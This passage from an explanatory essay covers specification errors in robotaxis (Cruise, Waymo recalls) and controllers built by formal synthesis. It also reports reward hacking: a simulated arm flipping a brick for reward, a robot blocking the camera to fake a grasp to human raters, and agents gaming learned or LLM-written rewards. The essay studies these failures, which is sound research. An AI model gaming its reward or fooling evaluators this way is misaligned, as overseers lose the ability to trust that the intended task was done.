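Cruise preferred to focus on the Nissan's role in the accident. In the law firm's words, the accident would not have happened "but for the human driver of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian". Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and the company's leaders described it as an extremely rare "edge case". Koopman accepts the statement about the Nissan as "narrowly true" but replies that robotaxis will regularly encounter problems caused by other people, and that a car knocking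 a pedestrian into the next lane is quite foreseeable. Even without a first collision, the pedestrian might have seen the Nissan coming and run back in front of the taxi.

The "but for" test also counts against Cruise, because nobody would have been dragged if the car had not pulled over. Cruise left the dragging out of its statements to the press and its first reports to the federal regulator. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Koopman thinks the suspension had more to do with officials feeling deceived than with the accident itself.

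### A rule that works for one car and fails for a fleet

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response to complaints about its taxis blocking traffic. Two years later, Waymo's taxis blocked traffic in San Francisco because they waited for help.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and put traffic lights out. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that the cars also sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a surge of requests and a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

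Waymo has not said how many requests came in or how many people were answering them, but made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose staff can answer 100 requests a minute, and each answer takes half a minute. During a blackout, each car can drive for 5 minutes before it has to ask about another junction. If n cars are on the road and the staff are working flat out, each car gets an answer once every n/100 minutes. It spends 5 of those minutes driving and the rest standing still:

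waiting time = n/100 − 5 minutes

This holds once the staff can't keep up. A single car waits only half a minute, the time an answer takes. Even with 500 cars, the staff can roughly keep up. With 1,000 cars, each one gets an answer every 10 minutes and spends 5 of those minutes waiting, so about 500 cars are stopped in the road at any moment. Each car is the same in all three cases, and its requests are equally reasonable.

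The rule depended on a domain assumption that staff would answer quickly. This is normally true because cars run into difficulties at different times. In a blackout, hundreds of cars have the same difficulty at once, so whether the assumption holds for one car depends on the others. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. To fix the problem, it gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

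The requirement had arguably changed as well. Waiting at a dark junction may be safest for a car and its passengers, but a city also needs its junctions clear. The law scholar Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stationary Waymo cars were blocking other Waymo cars. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats every car as independent. Smith has also pushed for SAE J3016 to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition that would exclude simply pausing in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver would not.

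There is no sign that the cars misperceived anything, so the blackout seems a fairly clear case of a specification error, but the evidence is mostly Waymo's own account. Smith openly speculated about other possible causes, including a loss of wireless contact and cars rejecting advice from staff. Smith's third suggestion, a poor system for handling more requests than staff could answer, fits what Waymo later reported.

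Cruise's taxi moved when it should have stayed put, and Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake. Neither "stop and wait for a human" nor "get out of the traffic" is safe as a general rule, and a designer who corrects one mistake can easily cause the other.

### What the recall filings describe

In the United States, a recall can consist of a software update. The manufacturer describes the defect on a form for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. Five Waymo recalls bear on whether a rule or perception was at fault:

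| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Had the software recognised the situation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off before a stopped school bus had finished loading or unloading | Yes |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not stop | Yes |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Not always |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Apparently not always |
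| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Probably, at first |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers the school-bus recall, describes a conflict between two rules in Waymo's software. The first was meant to keep the car from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including school buses. The second was meant to keep the car still while a bus had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. When the software calculated that a waiting car might be impeding the bus, the first rule took precedence and the car drove on. The remedy gave the second rule priority.

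The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this problem until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a bus as being in the bus's way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions resulting from the fault, and it finished updating its cars on 17 November. But officials in the Austin school district counted at least five more illegal passes after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Either the fix was incomplete or the rule conflict was not the only cause.

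The flood recall is simpler. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and carried on at reduced speed. Its perception worked, but its response was wrong. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. In the formula W, S ⊢ R, this remedy leaves the driving rules (S) unchanged and tries to make a domain assumption (W) true, much like fencing off the warehouse aisle.

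For the construction zones, the filing does not choose. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behavior to giving the avoidance of other freeway hazards too high a priority "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. Its list of incidents separates the two a little:

- On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones planned in advance. This is failed recognition.
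- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Here the filing gives both explanations, and it does not name the other hazards.

Some press coverage omitted the explanation about wrong priorities. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* described the problem as software that repeatedly failed to recognise closures.

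The remedy doesn't settle the matter either. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It made these changes together, so even complete success would not have shown which one mattered, and they did not fully succeed. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and its cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. That day it updated the software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed, as Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports from the recall notice.

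California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited two recent incidents, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The Associated Press, in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, so it may not be the same event as the three entries on 9 November. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets. According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time in 2026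 that safety problems had led Waymo to halt freeway rides in California.

Two recalls followed on 19 November. The wording that Wilkins quotes for closed lanes, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid", again covers both perception and response. The police hand-signal recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped, which resembles the school-bus problem, though the cause may differ. Waymo had dealt with that fault through a software update before it filed the recall. It was still working on a final remedy for closed lanes on 30 November and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

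The incident on Interstate 280 shows how a missing rule and failed recognition can be hard to tell apart. In a "traffic break", patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back while crews clear the road ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by the first one he or she met but staying behind the police anyway, and argues that driving is a social activity as much as a matter of rules. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. Its software may have detected every patrol car accurately but had no rule for this formation, or it may have had a rule but failed to recognise the formation. If nobody had defined a traffic break for the software, it had no such category to recognise, and the two explanations describe the same failure.

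### When is the label justified?

A critic could fairly object that any of these failures can be called a "specification error", because somebody can always write down afterwards a rule that would have prevented it, such as "stay still if a leg is visible beside the wheel". Even a misperception becomes a specification error if the missing rule is "recognise pedestrians correctly". Used this broadly, the term explains nothing and doesn't help engineers work out what to repair.

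To avoid this, the label should rest on evidence that could have shown it to be wrong. A good start is a record, made before the accident, of what the software was supposed to do. Cruise's rule for side impacts qualifies because it already existed and the taxi followed it. A log can also show whether the software had correctly identified the situation when it responded. According to the filing on flooded roads, the software had done so.

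Better still, investigators could rerun the decision in Cruise's software, changing only the diagnosis from "side impact" to "frontal impact with a pedestrian". If the taxi still pulled over, its rules would be at fault whatever its sensors had detected. If it stayed still, the rules would have been adequate for a correct diagnosis, leaving the question of whether they should have allowed for a wrong one. A rerun of more than a moment or two would need simulated traffic that reacts to the taxi.

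By this standard, the school-bus recall best fits the label, since Waymo named the two rules, the release that brought them into conflict and the change that reordered them. The later violations in Austin weaken that case somewhat. The construction-zone cases do not yet justify the label, because it depends on whether the software had marked a lane as closed when the car drove into it. Waymo's 2 July filing on these cases does not include that information, and its box for "description of the cause" is blank.

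## Can a program be proved correct and still do the wrong thing?

A mathematical proof could in principle catch a fault like the conflict between Waymo's two school-bus rules before any car drove. Testers can try only some of the situations a program may meet, but if engineers write "the car never moves off while the bus's stop arm is out" as a formula, a tool can check it against every run the program allows. A proved program can still do the wrong thing, either because it satisfies the formula in a way nobody intended or because the formula doesn't match the world.

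### Building a controller from a formula

Engineers can write a program and then prove that it satisfies a formula, or they can write only the formula and have a tool construct a program that satisfies it. The second method, called synthesis, makes the limits of proof easy to see, because the formula is the tool's only information about what the engineers want. If no program can satisfy the formula, the tool reports that the formula is "unrealizable".

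The formulas use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Two of them do most of the work:

- "Always p" means that p holds at every step of a run. "The robot and the person are never in the same cell" is a condition of this kind.
- "Infinitely often p" means that, however long the run has lasted, p will hold again at some later step. "The robot keeps returning to its charger" is an example.

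A requirement that a robot make deliveries "infinitely often" sets no deadline. A robot that takes a year for each delivery still meets it, and no finite recording can prove that the robot has stopped for good.

For an arbitrary temporal formula, synthesis can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length. According to Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, work on robots has mostly used a restricted form called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, which is much faster to solve. *Spectra* (2019) lists the three kinds of condition it allows: conditions on the starting state, "always" conditions and "infinitely often" conditions. Each one is either an assumption about the robot's environment or a guarantee about the robot, and the whole specification is an implication:

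environment assumptions → robot guarantees

In the formula W, S ⊢ R, the assumptions correspond to W, and S corresponds to the finished controller's rules for responding to its inputs. The guarantees are requirements limited to what the controller can sense or set. Researchers use "specification" more broadly than S, to mean the whole implication from assumptions to guarantees. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes the two halves as asymmetric because a controller can enforce the guarantees, while the assumptions describe only how people expect the environment to behave.

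The tool finds a controller by treating the implication as a game between the robot and an imaginary opponent who controls everything else. At each step the opponent moves first, choosing any inputs that the assumptions permit, such as where a person walks. The robot sees these inputs and then chooses its outputs. The game goes on forever. As long as the robot keeps its "always" guarantees, it can win in two ways:

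- every "infinitely often" guarantee comes true infinitely often, or
- at least one "infinitely often" assumption does not.

The tool finds the positions from which the robot can win whatever the opponent does. If the starting position is one of them, the robot's winning moves make up the controller. The second way of winning is needed because a robot that has to pass through a door cannot do its job if the door never opens again. The specification therefore assumes that the door opens infinitely often, and the robot wins if it doesn't.

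### Winning by making an assumption fail

An implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. A shopkeeper who promises to deliver if the customer pays has not broken the promise when no payment arrives, even if the shopkeeper locked the door to keep the customer out. When a specification requires a guarantee only if an assumption holds, a controller can likewise satisfy it by making the assumption false. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives a very small example in which the assumption is that a certain signal will at some point go high, but the controller itself sets that signal. If the controller keeps the signal low forever, it satisfies the whole specification without meeting the guarantee.

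Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show the same thing happening to a robot in a maze of six cells, labelled here with letters:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A: robot's goal | B | C: obstacle's goal |
| D: obstacle's goal and start | E | F: robot's goal and start |

Walls separate A from D and C from F, so the only way between the rows is through B and E. The robot shares the maze with a second robot, which acts as a moving obstacle. On each turn the obstacle moves first, then the robot, each by at most one cell and never into an occupied one. The guarantee is that the robot visits A and F infinitely often. The robot could not do this if the obstacle stayed in E forever, so the specification assumes that the obstacle visits C and D infinitely often.

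This specification was given to slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool. The table compares the intended behavior with the actual result for an obstacle that heads straight for its goals.

| Turn | Obstacle | Robot as intended | Robot as synthesized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | D | F | F |
| 1 | E | Waits at F | Waits at F |
| 2 | B | E | E |
| 3 | C | B | D |
| 4 | Stays at C | A, its goal | Stays at D |
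| 5 | B | Waits at A | Stays at D |
| 6 | E | B | Stays at D |
| 7 | D, if free | E | Stays at D |

In the intended version, the robot is back at F on turn 8 and the cycle starts again, but in the synthesized version it stays in D forever. The obstacle can then never return to D, so the assumption is false and the specification requires nothing of the robot. If the obstacle instead stays in D on the first turn, the synthesized robot moves to E and remains there, trapping the obstacle behind the wall. The synthesized robot never reaches A in either case, but the proof that it satisfies the specification is valid.

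The tool calculates correctly. It finds the winning positions by starting from the robot's goal and working backwards, adding positions from which the robot can force its way closer. It also adds positions where the robot can hold out for as long as an assumption remains unfulfilled. This step is meant for cases where the robot has to wait, such as at F until the obstacle moves. But the standard algorithm treats a robot that is blocking the obstacle the same as one that is waiting for it to move.

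### Two ways to close the loophole

Before using a specification, engineers can test whether it is well-separated, meaning that the robot can never force an assumption to fail. A tool replaces the guarantees with an impossible one, "infinitely often false", and solves the game again. The robot can now win only by forcing an assumption to fail, so if it can win from any reachable position, the specification is not well-separated. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, evaluated such a check on 79 specifications and found that failures were common. Their tool also finds a minimal set of assumptions that causes the failure.

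The engineer still has to choose a repair. Ehlers and Raman describe two robots sharing a small grid, where the specification assumes that the second robot will eventually move away if the first one stands still beside it. In the top row, the first robot can box the second one in, which makes the assumption fail. Adding an exception for the top row removes every such position, and the specification can still be met.

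Majumdar and colleagues instead change the algorithm so that the controller must be non-conflicting, which means that at every point in a run the environment must still have some way to fulfil its "infinitely often" assumptions. Engineers cannot add this requirement to the specification as another guarantee, because a GR(1) guarantee covers only what does happen in a run, not what could still happen at each point. The new algorithm lets the robot wait only where a path towards its goal remains open. For the six-cell maze, it produces the intended behavior.

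The non-conflicting controller is larger and slower to compute. For the six-cell maze, it had 46 states, compared with 10 for the blocking controller. For a maze with 20 rows, the standard algorithm took 21 seconds to build a controller with 64 states, while the new one took 201 seconds and built one with 5,799. But the smaller controllers all blocked the obstacle instead of doing the task, which accounts for most of the difference in size. When the obstacle could jump over the robot, making blocking impossible, the standard algorithm needed 3,926 states for the 20-row maze.

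In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert also synthesize controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying its assumptions, even when the specification would allow them to.

Non-conflicting controllers still rely on the environment being able to use the path they leave open. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the second robot might need to recharge in D before going on to C. On turn 2 the first robot has moved to E and is waiting for C to fill, so the second robot cannot get past it to recharge, and both wait forever. The model included a way out that the real robot could not take. Neither method checks whether the assumptions are true.

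### A forklift in a corner

Both kinds of failure appeared on a physical robot in Maoz and Ringert's (2016) case study, *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*. Their Lego forklift had two wheel motors, a lift motor, two distance sensors, a sensor to recognise stations and an emergency button. They started from six informal requirements, such as "Do not run into obstacles" and "Always keep on delivering cargo", and turned them into a formal specification step by step. They required the controller to behave sensibly on the real robot as well as in theory.

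One variant waited 2 seconds after each command to let the motors finish. The other ran continuously, at about 50 milliseconds per cycle, and received a signal when the lift had finished.

| | With 2-second delay | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 7 | 9 |
| Guarantees | 12 | 14 |
| Yes/no variables | 23 | 26 |
| Time to check and build | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| States in the controller | 3,412 | 2,888 |

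An early version of the specification assumed that whenever the forklift turned, the distance sensor would read "clear" at the next step. The researchers inspected the synthesized controller and were satisfied. On the floor, the forklift drove into a corner, turned 90 degrees to face the other wall, and stopped. They weakened the assumption so that turning would eventually lead to a clear reading. Now the forklift turned once and waited for the obstacle to go away, which was reasonable if one turn guaranteed a clear path. The final version assumed a clear reading would come only if the forklift kept turning or backing up instead of stopping or driving forward.

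This was a false domain assumption, like the belief that the floor behind the warehouse cart stays empty.

An early version of the forklift's specification had the same loophole as the maze's. It assumed that the station sensor's reading would not change while the forklift stood still, and that driving forward would eventually take the forklift out of the station. The synthesized controller drove the forklift forward and, if it was still in the station one step later, stopped it for good. The stationary forklift never left the station, so the second assumption failed and the robot no longer had to deliver anything. The researchers found the cause with a tool that labelled each of the controller's transitions with its purpose, such as preventing an assumption from coming true. That controller had only 80 states, but later ones became too large to inspect by hand.

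The 2-second delay was also a domain assumption, although no formula included it. The proof was about a sequence of steps, and it held only if each physical action finished within one step. When the researchers ran the first controller without the delay, the forklift drove over cargo it should already have lifted. It also began lowering cargo at a station, finished only after driving off, and then treated the cargo as an obstacle.

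The specification assumed that the forklift would never meet more than two obstacles between stations. In the continuous variant, a flickering distance sensor made it look as though the forklift had met more, and from then on it drove forward without stopping for obstacles. "Do not run into obstacles" was the first requirement on the list, but the program was guaranteed to meet the requirements only while the assumptions held.

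A study of one robot in one laboratory cannot show how often such failures occur, and Maoz and Ringert did not report a rate. The study is more useful as evidence of how these failures occur even when the code behaves as proved, as it did in each of these cases.

### Controllers that give up on the task

A decade later, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, found the loophole in specifications generated largely by a program. They synthesize supervisors, which select a robot's next high-level action, such as "move" or "place item", and receive only a signal that the action completed or failed. They compared ways of writing the specification in four domains: a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter. The coffee maker and the delivery robot each had a simpler and a fuller version, making six comparisons.

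No supervisor can guarantee a delivery if every move may fail forever, so the specification has to assume something about failure. A natural assumption is that attempts eventually succeed, which the researchers first wrote as "infinitely often, either the robot is not attempting a move or the move succeeds". But the delivery robot has to log each failure before it tries again, and it isn't attempting a move while it logs. The assumption therefore holds even if every move fails, and the tool correctly reported the specification as unrealizable.

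The obvious repair is to add a "pending" flag, which is set when the robot attempts a move and cleared only when a move succeeds. The new assumption is "infinitely often, either no move is pending or a move succeeds". This makes the specification realizable and seems to capture what the programmer meant, but the robot can make the assumption false by never attempting another move after one fails. The flag then stays set, and no move can succeed because none is attempted.

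The delivery robot was supposed to take butter and bread from the kitchen to the dining table. In one synthesized supervisor, three states formed a closed loop in which the robot kept trying to place an item and never moved again. The supervisor satisfied its specification, but the robot could not finish the delivery once the supervisor entered the loop.

In the simpler delivery task, all 44 trials with the flag produced a supervisor with such a trap. These trials were not fully independent, since they used the same task with two encodings and 22 orders of declaring the variables. However, the trap also appeared in the fuller delivery task and in the quadcopter's specification. For one encoding of the quadcopter, the tool took more than nine hours to establish that the specification was realizable, but the resulting supervisor contained a trap. The specifications for the coffee maker and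 the river puzzle had the same weakness, but their supervisors happened to be usable.

In two specifications, the researchers added a guarantee that the robot must keep retrying, but this did not help. The tool returned the same supervisors as before, because a robot that makes an assumption fail no longer has to meet any of its guarantees, including the new one.

Conner and colleagues therefore built an auditor that examines the finished supervisor. It first traces every reachable transition to check that each action is followed by exactly one reported outcome and that no state is a dead end. It then groups states that can all reach one another and looks for a loop from which no path leads back to the goal. If it finds one, the software does not turn the supervisor into an executable robot program.

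The auditor and the well-separation check detect different things. Every supervisor with a trap came from a specification that had failed the well-separation check, but so did many good supervisors. In the delivery task, the check flagged assumptions that the robot never carries two items at once. When the researchers reworded these to apply to the next step instead of the current one, the check no longer flagged them, but the tool produced exactly the same supervisors. A failed check is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that the robot will misbehave.

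A clean audit shows that a path to the goal exists from every reachable state, but the robot might still circle forever without taking it. The quadcopter's "goal" included ending in a programmed failure, so passing the audit did not mean that the flight would succeed.

The paper recommends dropping the assumption about success and weakening the guarantee to "infinitely often, either the robot reaches its goal or an action fails". This was the only formulation that gave executable supervisors in all six comparisons under both encodings. It avoids the problem by requiring less of the robot, since a robot whose actions keep failing forever now satisfies its specification. That seems reasonable if somebody is watching for repeated failures, but it changes what people are asking for, and a warehouse manager might not accept it.

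### Proof and the world

Some philosophers think these difficulties are inherent in the idea of proving a program correct. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith describes an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a large Soviet missile attack in October 1960. The radar had detected its own signals reflected off the rising moon, which the designers had not anticipated.

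Cantwell Smith argues that every program works with a model of the world, and that a model has to leave things out to be useful. A proof of correctness shows only that the program is consistent with its specification, which is also a description based on a model. Mathematics has a good theory of how programs relate to models, but no comparable theory of how models relate to the world. The machine still acts on the world, including the parts the model left out. A proof would not have stopped the missile warning system from mistaking the rising moon for an attack unless somebody had thought to include the moon in the model.

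James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) places the gap between the abstract algorithm and the physical machine that runs it. People can prove things about an algorithm, as they can about triangles, because it is an abstract object. A running program is a physical process, and only observation can show what it will do. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance. In the terms of W, S ⊢ R, he doubts that anyone can prove that the physical machine carries out S, whereas Cantwell Smith's doubt is about proving W.

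Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, wrote an angry letter to the journal protesting that Fetzer's article attacked a claim that verification researchers did not make. According to them, these researchers knew that proofs concerned formal objects and never offered proofs as an absolute guarantee about hardware. Defenders can also answer that engineers can extend the proof below the program itself, by modelling the processor and proving the compiler and circuit design correct. This leaves less to take on trust, although engineers must still trust that their model of the circuit matches the physical one.

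Both sides seem to be right, but about different claims. If "verified" means that the physical robot is certain to behave well, then no program is verified, and no calculation has ever verified a bridge. Engineers still do calculations because they rule out many errors. Cantwell Smith's objection matters more for specification errors, because the forklift would have stayed in its corner even with a better processor.

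Conner and colleagues limit their formal claims in much the same way. Their formal results apply to the abstract supervisor and depend on the robot's components reporting outcomes accurately. They used tests and more than a dozen quadcopter flights to support what the formal results don't cover. On several flights the drone briefly lost its position tracking, and in each case they observed, the supervisor logged the failure and landed the drone as designed. They describe this as qualitative evidence, with too few flights to estimate reliability.

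### What proof does buy

A proof covers every case within the model. The traps in the delivery robot's supervisor depended on particular sequences of failures, which a tester might never have produced. The auditor finds such a trap by following the supervisor's transitions, even if nobody has thought of the sequence that leads to it.

A failed proof can also reveal a mistake in the specification. When Maoz and Ringert added the signal for a finished lift, their specification became unrealizable, meaning that no controller could guarantee to satisfy it. They worked through the environment's winning moves against the controller by hand and found that the lift could report the same action twice in a row. The second report would have made the controller record the cargo as unloaded immediately after loading it. They corrected the assumption before this could happen on the robot.

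Writing a formal specification also forces people to write down assumptions they might otherwise leave unstated. The mistaken assumption about the forklift's turning was one of a handful written down, so the researchers could find and change it. Formal specifications don't capture everything, as the missing 2-second delay shows, and not everyone who knows the warehouse can read the notation.

Synthesis makes errors harder to find in one respect. Ehlers and Raman observe that when people write a program and a specification separately, a disagreement between the two may reveal a mistake in either. A synthesized program agrees with its specification by construction, so comparing them cannot reveal a mistake.

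A proof can narrow the search for the cause of an accident. If the proof covers the software that was running, the software probably didn't depart from its specification. Investigators can then examine the hardware, the assumptions and the guarantees themselves, starting with whether each written assumption was true at the time.

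## What changes when a robot is given a goal or a sentence instead of steps?

The warehouse cart's programmer chose every movement the cart could make but overlooked one case. Many robots now get less detailed instructions. Engineers may write a reward function, a formula that scores behavior, and use a training program to find movements that score well. Or they may let people type a sentence and use a model to turn it into movements.

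Giving the cart a goal or a sentence could go wrong. Suppose the warehouse tried to teach it to keep clear of obstacles by awarding one point for every second its sensor read at least 0.5 m. A cart facing a pallet at 0.42 m could back up 8 cm, park and collect a point every second for the rest of the day. Or suppose somebody tells the cart to "make room for whoever is moving the pallet". The sentence leaves out how much room to make and the fact that people may be standing behind the cart.

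The programmer's omission mattered only if a person happened to walk up behind the cart. With a reward function, training tends to find the omissions, because exploiting them is often the easiest way to score. A model given a sentence has to guess what the sentence leaves out.

### A brick flipped instead of stacked

The best-known physical example comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), in which researchers trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. In reinforcement learning, the arm tries movements, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring movements more likely. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps.

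A reward for the finished stack alone taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never stack bricks. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for partial progress. In one of the simpler versions, the reward at each step was

- 1 if the bricks are stacked,
- 0.25 if they are not stacked but h ≥ 3 cm,
- 0 otherwise,

where h is the height of a reference point on the first brick above the table. The second line was meant to reward grasping. The paper justifies it by noting that such a height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". This is a domain assumption, and it is true if h is the height of the brick's lowest point. But at one stage of the design the researchers had used the wrong reference point, which DeepMind (2020) later described as the brick's bottom face. With a made-up brick height of 4 cm, the rewards would be:

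| Position of the first brick | Height of its bottom face | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 0 cm | 0 |
| Upside down on the table | 4 cm | 0.25 |
| Held 3 cm above the table | 3 cm | 0.25 |
| Stacked on the other brick | 4 cm | 1 |

The arm flipped the brick over and collected the grasping reward without holding anything.

Stacking was still worth more. If later rewards aren't discounted, an arm that flips the brick after 20 steps and then does nothing earns 0.25 for each of the remaining 130 steps, or 32.5 in total. An arm that lifts the brick after 40 steps and stacks it after 100 earns 0.25 for each of the 60 steps in between and 1 for each of the last 50, or 65 in total. But training builds on what the arm has already tried, and an arm is far more likely to knock a brick over by accident than to stack it. Once the arm can flip the brick, lifting it properly earns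 nothing extra. So training can produce the wrong behavior even when the reward function gives the intended behavior the highest score.

The researchers ran into two similar problems. In one case the arm learned a grip that was unsuitable for stacking, and in the other it held on to the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Their final controllers stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. The synthesized controllers that made their own assumptions fail also exploited omissions, but by calculation instead of trial and error.

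### A grasp that fooled the camera

An alternative to writing a formula is to ask people which behavior they prefer. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one. A program then looks for a reward function that explains the choices. If a and b are the total rewards it assigns to clips A and B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

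P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Equal totals give a prediction of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. The program adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the answers, while the robot trains on the current rewards. With 700 comparisons, this nearly matched training on the true reward in a set of simulated robotics tasks. About 900 comparisons taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, which are easy to judge but hard to define.

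When a robot learns from human feedback, people can reward only what they can see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The false assumption was that anything that looks like a grasp on video is a grasp. The researchers dealt with this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

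The timing of the comparisons also matters. When the researchers collected them all at the start, a program learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the behavior changes.

### Learned rewards in 2026

Researchers now train general-purpose reward models, which watch a video of a robot and score how well it carried out a written instruction. These models save a lot of labor. In *RoboReward*, Lee and Wagenmaker (2026) found that a real robot learned better with their reward model than with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model designed for robotics, though not as well as with rewards given by people. But *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated nut-assembly task in which a vision-language model's score rose throughout training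 even though the robot never completed the task.

Anyone who checked whether the nut was in place would notice that failure, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report one in *CriticHack* that is easier to miss. They used the reward model Robometer to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the rate of opening the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own check of whether the middle drawer was open, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

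Robometer had passed the usual test of telling successes from failures, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most failures in that test were easy to recognise because the attempts had achieved very little. Robometer scored only 0.54 at telling the right drawer from the wrong one.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises large departures from the starting behavior. The ideal result of such training is

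new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the attempt's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. When training is gentle, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave the right drawer 0.64 on average and the wrong drawer 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Both outcomes were therefore bound to grow at the expense of attempts that opened nothing.

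A rough check assumes that β = 0.5 and that every attempt earns the average for its outcome. The formula then predicts the right drawer in 30% of attempts and a wrong one in 23%. The training runs ended at about 27% and 25%.

The effect carried over to a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
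| None (starting behavior) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own check | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The 14-point difference in wrong drawers between Robometer and the simulator's check has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain.

The last row shows a repair. After each simulated attempt, the researchers moved every object the instruction did not name back to its original position, redrew the images and had Robometer score those. If the robot had opened the wrong drawer, the new images showed that drawer back in its original position, so the robot appeared to have achieved nothing. The repair needs a simulator during training but not afterwards.

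Researchers can also use the same rule to predict the problem before training, using only the scores of the starting behavior. The rule's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, although the researchers made two of the predictions after training. In one block-stacking layout where the rule predicted the problem, training with Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%.

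Language models can also write reward functions as code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly in small grid worlds, where a simulated agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect these rewards and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

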